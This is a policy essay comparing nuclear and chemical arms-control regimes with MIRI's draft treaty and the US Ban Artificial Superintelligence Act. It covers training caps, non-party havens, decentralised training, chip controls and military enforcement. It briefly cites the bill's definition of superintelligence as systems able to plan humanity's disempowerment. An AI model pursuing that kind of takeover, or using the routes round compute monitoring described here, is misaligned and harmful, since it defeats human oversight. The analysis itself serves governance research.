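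American and British intelligence agencies were following the network. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China*, which was carrying parts from the fourth shipment to Libya, agreed to divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers. The containers held 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for about a fifth of the planned plant if each machine needed one. The interception worked because Germany had influence over the shipowner and Italy had jurisdiction in its own port. But Tahir told the police that a Turkish supplier's consignment on the same ship went through to Libya, and that he sent more equipment through Dubai two weeks later. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

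The police concluded that the factory had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the seized parts, and Malaysian experts said that such parts could fit many ordinary machines. The police also argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Malaysia had joined, controls nuclear materials but not equipment. In fact, Article III also restricts equipment specially designed to produce bomb material, but the treaty binds governments, and Malaysia had no law that applied the restriction to companies. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the prime minister's son owned the factory, which is a reason for caution about the police's account of what its managers knew. Still, Malaysian law did have this gap, and Dubai had a similar one, because the United Arab Emirates passed its first general export control law only in 2007.

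Prosecutors achieved little. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan, who spent five years under house arrest, and foreign investigators never got to question him directly. Malaysia held Tahir under a security law that allowed detention without trial, then released him in 2008 without charge. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, an engineer in the network, to five and a half years in prison in 2008. Tinner, his brother and their father pleaded guilty in Switzerland in 2012 and did not have to return to prison, after the Swiss government had ordered much of the evidence destroyed. The convictions came in countries that already had export control laws, while prosecutors in Malaysia and Dubai had few laws under which they could charge anyone.

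### Resolution 1540 and the duty to legislate

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to close such gaps, including in states that had refused to join the nuclear, chemical or biological weapons treaties.

States must not help non-state actors obtain these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire, transport or transfer them, and must control the materials and equipment needed to build them. These controls must also cover goods that only pass through a country, as the Khan network's goods passed through Dubai. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) emphasises the duty to stop proliferation to non-state actors, "in particular for terrorist purposes".

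The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. It therefore places no limit on a government's own weapons programme, which made it easier for Pakistan, then a member of the Council, to vote for it. A similar order on AI could require every state to stop companies from doing unlicensed training runs. It would not stop a run by a government, or by a company with its government's permission, and a state that wanted to become a haven could grant that permission.

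The Council created a committee to monitor implementation, but the committee cannot punish states and relies heavily on their reports. It completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022. That November, months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had divided the Council, members unanimously extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. The next review is due before December 2027, according to the United Nations (2022).

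The clearest count of national laws covers only chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) that 166 of the treaty's 193 parties had adopted laws to implement it by July 2025. The other 27 had reported none, and only nine of them answered the organisation's latest request for information. Most had draft laws, but some drafts had been stalled for years. Any of these states that has no law against private chemical weapons work is breaching both the treaty and the Council's order, which was issued more than 20 years ago.

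Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. The Council normally responds to a particular crisis, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, with measures it can lift later. Resolution 1540 imposed general, permanent duties on every state, of the kind governments usually accept by negotiating and ratifying a treaty. India, which was not on the Council, said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its own parliament. Pakistan raised similar doubts before voting in favour.

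The legal case for the resolution is fairly strong. The UN Charter lets the Council decide what threatens international peace and does not limit it to one crisis at a time. The Council had already ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The objection is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and each can veto any rule that would constrain its own arsenal. An order on AI training would raise the same complaint about the United States and China.

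### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India's exemption

Countries that sell nuclear technology can also restrict it by agreement among themselves. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree on the group's guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export licences, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

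Since 1992 the group's rule has been that members sell reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear goods only to countries that accept international inspections at all their nuclear sites. The rule exempts the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. A separate list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

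The Khan network avoided these controls by manufacturing in Malaysia, which was outside the group. As the Malaysian police pointed out, most of the people involved came from European countries that belonged to it. But a German or Swiss export licence does not cover what an engineer does with ordinary machine tools in a Malaysian factory. Advanced AI chips would be easier to control because nobody can make them in a factory of 30 people.

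India refused inspections at its military sites, so for years it could buy very little from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 2008 many of its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India and urged the group to exempt it from the inspection rule, which the group did in September of that year. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

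Supporters argued that decades of isolation had not persuaded India to disarm, and that some inspections were better than none. India has since bought uranium from several countries, including Russia, France and Kazakhstan. Critics replied that imported fuel left India free to use more of its own uranium in weapons. Both arguments have merit, but the exemption weakened the pressure on other non-parties. Pakistan demanded equal treatment, and China built it two more reactors, claiming that an older agreement allowed the sale. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China has blocked the application because India is not a party to the NPT.

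Unlike the non-parties that the Montreal Protocol exempted from its trade bans, India received much of the benefit of NPT membership without accepting the treaty's central limit, having no nuclear weapons. A training cap would face similar pressure if a large country refused to join and chipmakers wanted its business.

### The holdouts and North Korea

The NPT is close to universal, with about 190 parties. The main countries outside it are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed. Independent estimates in 2025 put India's arsenal at about 180 nuclear warheads, Pakistan's at about 170 and Israel's at about 90, though Israel does not confirm that it has any.

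These three countries have reason to stay out of the treaty because they would have to disarm before joining. It recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a weapon before 1967. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before it joined in 1991, but its government was ending apartheid and the wars on its borders were winding down, which made the weapons less useful. India and Pakistan still regard each other as a military threat. Export restrictions made the three countries' programmes slower and more expensive, but did not persuade any of them to give up its weapons.

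North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must explain what those events are. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993. Other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions.

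North Korea built a reactor and separated plutonium while it was still a party to the NPT. A country could misuse a training treaty in the same way, by joining to keep its supply of chips, building large data centers and then leaving. Drafters could make this harder by keeping chips under supplier control or requiring states that withdraw to return them. The NPT has no return requirement, and one would be hard to enforce against a government that had already decided to break with the other parties.

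### Following citizens abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Article VII (text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires each party to make these activities crimes on its own territory and to extend its criminal law to such activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". France must therefore be able to prosecute a French chemist who makes nerve gas in a country outside the treaty.

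States can usually choose whether their laws apply to their nationals abroad, but this duty removes that choice. Parties must also give each other legal assistance. Because nearly all of them ban chemical weapons, prosecutors are much less likely to struggle to get evidence from abroad, as Italy does in surrogacy cases.

| Parties that have reported | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any law implementing the Convention | 142 | 166 |
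| Laws covering all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law fully extended to nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

The OPCW lists nine more parties that have partially extended their criminal law, which leaves 52 that have not reported doing so. These counts rely on the states' own reports, and some states have given inconsistent answers from one year to the next.

The duty does not cover companies. If Larch's home state, Arden, applied the same rule to AI training, it could prosecute its own citizens for directing a banned run in Belmar, but it would need a separate law to punish Larch itself.

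The best-known prosecution of this general kind is that of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, in the 1980s. He lived in Iraq until 2003 and then returned to the Netherlands, where a court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. An appeal court later increased his sentence to 17 years. The prosecutors used Dutch war crimes law because the sales took place before the Convention existed. The case shows that a state can punish a citizen for trade conducted abroad, but may have to wait many years for him to come home.

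Countries can also be slow to update their national laws. In 2019 the parties added new chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to the Convention's list of the most dangerous ones, a change that bound all parties from June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 were known to have put it into effect at home. Some countries refer directly to the treaty's list in their laws, but others copy it into their own statutes or regulations and may have to amend them each time the list changes. Governments would have the same difficulty if they agreed to lower a training threshold as developers became more efficient, and developers could train in whichever country was slowest to update its law.

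### The ban on trading chemicals with non-parties

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe the rules on trade.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned |
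| 2: some industrial use, but not in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed with a certificate from the recipient state |

For the first three years, parties could still trade Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty that certified how they would use them. This gave governments time to join before they lost access. The ban that followed exempts products that contain only small concentrations of the chemicals, and consumer goods packaged for personal use. An outside state receiving Schedule 3 chemicals must name the final users, give the purpose and promise not to pass the chemicals on.

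Rautenbach and Kumar, who worked for the OPCW, say that the trade measures helped to persuade states to join, but they give no evidence that separates this effect from others. The American ratification debate provides some such evidence. In a paper reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the White House warned that restrictions meant for "rogue states" would fall on American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty. The chemical industry's trade association estimated that $600 million in annual sales were at risk. The United States ratified four days before the Convention came into force. The threat of lost trade gave an influential industry a reason to lobby for ratification, but the industry had already supported the treaty for years, and the government also had security reasons to ratify.

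The ban had much less effect on the states that still stay out. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. They lose little, because industry uses only small quantities of the chemicals they cannot buy. Parties did not ban trade in the more widely used Schedule 3 chemicals, which would hurt most to lose. Businesses also use AI chips widely, so a training treaty that banned chip sales to outsiders would go further than the chemical treaty does.

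Membership also did not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that date.

### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia had no law covering Khan's centrifuge parts, but it now restricts exports of Nvidia chips. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 requires permits for the export, transit and transhipment of listed goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction, and regulates the brokers who arrange such deals. The Khan affair had shown the need for such a law, and Resolution 1540 required one, but Malaysia took six years to pass it. The lower house approved the bill in April 2010, shortly before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The timing suggests that it took American diplomacy as well as the Council's order to get the law passed.

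Under section 12 of the act, an exporter who knows or suspects that goods not on the official list will support a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry used this section to bring advanced AI chips under control with immediate effect. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that the ministry announced a permit requirement for all exports, transhipments and transits of such chips from the United States. *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) notes that the announcement came a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The ministry said it wanted to stop companies from using Malaysia to get around US controls.

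The legal basis is weaker than the announcement implied. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) notes that the act defines a restricted activity as one connected with weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an exporter who believes that the chips will train a chatbot in Shanghai has nothing to report. The ministry reads the act more broadly, and an exporter could challenge that reading in court. A deliberate breach carries up to ten years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to 20 million ringgit for a company.

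The Megaspeed affair tested the rule in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because nobody had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports the check and the ministry's position that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. By early December the government had announced no prosecution over the chips.

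Malaysia has been more cooperative in practice than that position suggests. It promised to tell data center operators not to serve firms blacklisted by the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. It depends on American chips for an industry that accounted for more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. But China is its largest trading partner, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition politician asked whether a recent trade agreement with Washington could oblige Malaysia to join American sanctions on China.

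The act controls chips when they leave, but Malaysia requires no permit to import them. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Without import records, customs officers cannot easily tell whether a company's chips are missing. Johari has proposed a law that would make data centers disclose how many chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

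Better records would help against smuggling but would not stop offshore training, because the chips that Chinese developers rent in Johor never leave Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that data centers do not have to identify their end users, and that people in the industry think about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market. To enforce a training cap, Malaysia would need a law on how companies use computing power, and that law would drive away some of its largest customers.

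## Two proposed bans on superintelligence and the states outside them

Two proposals would create the kind of training cap that Malaysia would need a new law to enforce. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Both are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

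Scher and colleagues accept that a halt fails unless it covers every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The six-month estimate may already be too long. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable parameters was about three months behind the best models sold to the public.

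### The caps in the draft treaty

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level developers had already passed when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but further training of any model that predates the treaty counts as "post-training", which is capped at 10^23 FLOP.

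Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor the run and could pause it. It could also exempt safe projects, such as medical software or self-driving cars, from the caps.

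Because inspectors cannot count the FLOP of a run they do not know about, the draft also limits hardware. A party must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit equals 253,184 TPP, about one forty-seventh of the limit in the US rule on renting chips. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it.

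The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The restricted areas include more efficient training methods, faster AI chips and ways to spread training across distant computers.

### What the draft does about non-parties

The treaty could not bind states that stay out, so its clauses on outsiders tell the parties how to treat them.

| Article | What parties must or may do | Consequence for a non-party |
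|---|---|---|
| I | Help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent ASI in non-parties | Other states will not protect its projects |
| VI | Submit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the Technical Body for approval | It loses its main suppliers |
| VIII | Refuse to conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research | Its scientists lose partners and results from abroad |
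| X | Refrain from interfering with verification, while the United States and China gather their own intelligence | Foreign agencies will look for its data centers |
| XII | Respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI, with measures up to military force | It could face sanctions, cyber operations or attack |

Article I also lets only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. But a company in a non-party could rent monitored chips in a party's data center, because the operator would remain under inspection. The treaty's inspectors would be concerned with what the customer did with the chips, whereas under the US rule of November 2026, whether a supplier needs a licence for a large rental depends on where the customer is headquartered.

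Rental would benefit a small country that wants AI services but doesn't want to train large models. A country with ambitious developers has more reason to stay out. If Malaysia joined, its companies would need American and Chinese approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and would have to give inspectors access to their training data. Malaysia would have no vote, because the Executive Council that governs the treaty starts with only the United States and China. Joining would cost Malaysia little, though, since the Council's members pay the regular budget.

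Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because the two largest powers will press them to and because governments will come to understand the risks. They propose offering states security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions if those are not enough. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

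### How quickly an outsider could pass the cap

Scher and colleagues use a speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision for an H100, and the same figure can be used to test the hardware limit. The times below assume that the chips run at that peak speed throughout. Real training would probably take about three times as long.

| Amount of training | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
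| 10^22 FLOP, where approval becomes necessary | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP, the cap on post-training | 10 weeks | 28 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP, the cap on new models | 2 years | 12 days |

The 16-chip limit works well against the largest banned runs, because anyone who kept to it would need two years, and more likely six, to reach 10^24 FLOP. It works less well for the smaller runs that would need approval. A university could pass 10^22 FLOP within a month on an unmonitored cluster, and inspectors would have to learn of it some other way.

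Countries outside the treaty would have no limit on cluster size. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and draw about one megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Smugglers have already brought far more chips than that into China, and many countries already have the chips without smuggling. If Malaysia and Indonesia stayed outside the treaty, a developer there could pass 10^24 FLOP in hours using a fraction of the hardware in Johor and Batam.

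Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the total they make up, so old chips will still matter as new ones flood the market. They want intelligence agencies and police in the member states to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. That could work inside the coalition. In states that have not joined, the coalition could gather intelligence but not send in police.

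Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would not by itself create a superintelligence, since developers have already trained many such models and none is superintelligent. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. A non-party with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at peak speed, and probably nearly ten in practice, to reach 10^26 FLOP, which the largest developers passed in 2025. For now, a small non-party could easily break the cap but could not come close to the frontier through computing power alone.

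### Cheaper training, scattered chips and researchers who leave

That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues that found the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If the trend continued outside the coalition, the cap would become ineffective within a few years.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for what once took 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s at peak speed |
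|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

By the same arithmetic, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 cap in a little over four years. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly possible nor desirable. They propose banning research for this reason. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, as much as the average trend does in nearly two years.

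Ho and colleagues measured progress over a period before AI systems contributed much to AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This is a reason to expect the threefold figure to be too low, although METR's estimate does not measure training efficiency directly. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control how people use finished models as well as limit training. Their draft does not impose such controls on chips outside the monitored facilities, and people in countries that had not joined would keep any models they had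 already downloaded.

Decentralised training, in which distant computers train one model together over the internet, weakens the limit on cluster size. In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. Each server held eight H100s, half the draft treaty's limit. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text, so it would have needed approval under the treaty. Others have since trained larger models this way.

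The draft covers training runs split across many sites. Chips count as a single cluster if their operators network them to work together, even if they are on different continents. A second test covers servers joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, which few connections outside data centers reach. The draft also caps a cluster's total memory, because decentralised methods need each site to hold a large part of the model. These rules would make a scattered run illegal in a party's territory, but they do not make it easier to find. Sixty-three separate sites with 16 H100s each would have the same theoretical speed as the 1,000-chip cluster in the first table, though slow connections would reduce their actual speed. Owners of sites in non-party states would be breaking no law.

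People who know how to train models can also move abroad. Scher and colleagues think the restricted research needs skills that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have, few enough for governments to interview and keep in touch with. As a model for keeping them occupied, the draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Soviet Union collapsed. Nuclear expertise has spread this way before. Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about centrifuges while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took the knowledge home to Pakistan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

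Stopping researchers at the border would be hard to justify because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, with a narrow exception for needs such as national security. A state can more easily let them leave and regulate what they do abroad. The United States did this in October 2022, when it required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and some American engineers at Chinese companies stopped work. The rule worked because the engineers wanted to keep their ties to the United States. It could not have restrained their Chinese colleagues, and a treaty could not restrain a researcher who was a citizen of a country outside it.

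### Whether parties may use force against a non-party

Article XII of the draft covers outsiders that trade restrictions do not stop. If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to develop ASI, parties may restrict trade and assets, impose visa bans, go to the UN Security Council or, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military operations. They must publicly explain their reasons, limit the harm to others and stop when the targeted activity stops. The Executive Council then reviews whether the operation was necessary and proportionate.

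The threshold for "credible evidence" may be lower than it sounds. Article II of the draft presumes that AI development that exceeds the training limits without the Technical Body's authorisation aims to create ASI. If parties applied that presumption to outsiders, a training run a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's would meet the threshold. The presumption spares parties a hopeless argument about a developer's intentions, but it could lead them to bomb a data center that was training a translation model.

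International law leaves members of a ban little room to use force against states outside it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

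A training run is not an armed attack. Many states accept that a government need not wait to be attacked before using force, but the traditional test for acting first is strict. It comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that takes weeks, and whose product may be harmless, does not meet that test.

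Israel said it was preventing a future nuclear attack when it bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The United States defended its June 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear sites as collective self-defence. Many international lawyers rejected that defence because they saw no imminent Iranian attack. The Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn the attack. Powerful states can therefore sometimes escape the consequences of a preventive strike, though that does not make it lawful.

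The treaty could not authorize an attack on a non-party, because that state would not have consented to the treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties also prevail over its duties under any other treaty. The treaty's Article XII would have a somewhat better legal basis against a party, which had agreed to it, although that state could argue that it had withdrawn its consent by the time of the attack.

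MIRI answers that states have always acted to eliminate threats to their security, regardless of treaties, and that Chapter VII of the Charter is a precedent for lawful military action. It also presents the draft as a way to avoid war, because governments that feared ASI might attack one another without inspections or a way to settle disputes. The argument about war is the strongest. The historical argument shows how states behave, but not whether the law permits it. Chapter VII is a sound precedent, but it gives the power to the Security Council, not to a coalition. Even with the United States and China in favour, a resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. That would be hard to get, though much easier than if Washington and Beijing disagreed.

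Milder measures raise fewer legal problems. A state can usually refuse visas or chips without giving a reason, and members of the World Trade Organization can invoke an exception for essential security. Freezing another government's property is harder to justify, as is a cyber operation that wipes its servers. A state may sometimes break its obligations to a country as a countermeasure if that country has broken its own, but a non-party that trains a large model has not broken the treaty.

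Scher and colleagues would say that these objections underestimate the danger. They consider a single ASI built by a non-party comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, few governments would let the Charter stop them from using force. But Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap because nobody knows which training runs are dangerous, and that uncertainty makes it hard to show that any particular strike is necessary. Force is also hardest to use against the outsiders that matter most, because an attack on a data center in Russia or India would risk nuclear war, the same kind of disaster they compare ASI to.

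### Leaving the treaty and catching up from outside

Under Article XV, a party must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, four times as long as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. During that year, the Technical Body and the Executive Council may act to ensure that the departing state cannot pursue ASI afterwards, and the state must cooperate. This would address the problem that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT exposed.

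The length of the notice period matters less than whether a state still has its chips when the period ends. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at a third of peak speed. If inspectors had removed the chips during the notice period, the state would have to get new ones, and few suppliers would be willing to sell them. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that shut down the chip industry, which might have lengthened such a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to leave chips in use because governments would be less likely to accept a treaty that banned them.

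The withdrawal clause could work for most states, since the United States and China could enforce it together. It would be nearly useless if one of those two left. The Executive Council acts by consensus and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so until its notice expired, that country could block the steps meant to disarm it.

A non-party that made steady progress would put pressure on the treaty even if nobody withdrew. The parties would have capped their own training at 10^24 FLOP, so the outsider's models would eventually surpass theirs, and the parties' companies and armed forces would start asking why they were still complying. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar dilemma over secret projects, in which leaders weigh the risk that someone else builds ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. An outsider working openly would make the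 choice more urgent because everyone could see its progress.

The coalition's best protection is therefore its head start. If nearly all chips and researchers were in member states from the start, an outsider would progress slowly, and the parties would have years to persuade or obstruct it. Each year without a treaty puts more chips in more countries and makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues believed their draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that later developments could weaken it.

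### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill would not need another country's agreement, but it would mostly restrict American developers. Sanders's office announced the plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk and ten times the draft treaty's cap.

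*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. MIRI's draft treaty uses only a definition similar to the second. A model that matched skilled people at most office work could be illegal under the American bill without being superintelligence under the treaty, provided its training stayed below the treaty's caps.

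The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as prohibiting anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally. One characteristic is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research, and argues that the bill would therefore outlaw products that the leading companies already use. This reading of the text is persuasive. Sponsors who want to stop AI from improving itself may welcome that result, but they would have to explain it to the millions of people who use those models.

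Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." According to Reason, these penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

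The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, commits the United States to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls, so that nobody develops superintelligence anywhere. These commitments direct the US government but impose no duties on foreign states, so a developer in Beijing could continue as before unless Washington won an agreement or cut off its chip supply. The release does not mention American companies that train abroad, or their foreign subsidiaries.

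### How far an American ban would follow a company abroad

The bill's reach abroad would depend on the presumption that federal laws apply only within US territory. The Supreme Court applied it in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange, then sued in New York over misleading figures from the bank's Florida subsidiary. The court ruled against them because American securities law covers transactions in the United States, even though some of the alleged deception took place in Florida.

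*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether the law gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. If it does not, the court identifies the conduct the law focuses on and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States. The Supreme Court found that part of the federal racketeering law did apply abroad, because Congress had built it on other crimes that expressly covered foreign conduct.

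General words such as "any person" do not pass the first step, so a ban providing only that no person may develop a prohibited system would need further wording to cover a training run in Johor. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it expressly covered conduct by US nationals abroad. A similar sentence in an AI law could name American citizens, American companies and the foreign subsidiaries they control, though other governments would probably object to including the subsidiaries, as they have before.

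Without such a sentence, much would depend on the four verbs that Reason quotes. An American company that paid for a run in Malaysia from its bank in New York would be funding it from the United States. If its engineers wrote the code and launched the run from San Francisco, prosecutors could argue that part of the development happened there, although *Morrison* shows that some domestic activity is not always enough. Bringing the finished parameters home would count as possessing them in the United States, and offering the model to American customers would count as deploying it. The ban on possession would also cover an American who downloaded a Chinese model with any of the six characteristics.

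The hardest case is a foreign subsidiary that uses its own money and staff and sells only to customers outside the United States. A court would probably hold that the ban did not apply. Prosecutors might cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court allowed a fraud law to apply at sea because the victim was a government-owned corporation. The Court reasoned that laws against some crimes against the government would make little sense if they stopped at the border. A court might accept that argument for a system built to overthrow the government, but would be less likely to accept it for a training run that merely passed 10^25 FLOP during the pause.

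The government could still influence such a subsidiary through controls on chips, since US export rules apply to American technology abroad. The bill's export control policy may therefore do more to limit foreign training than its prison terms would.

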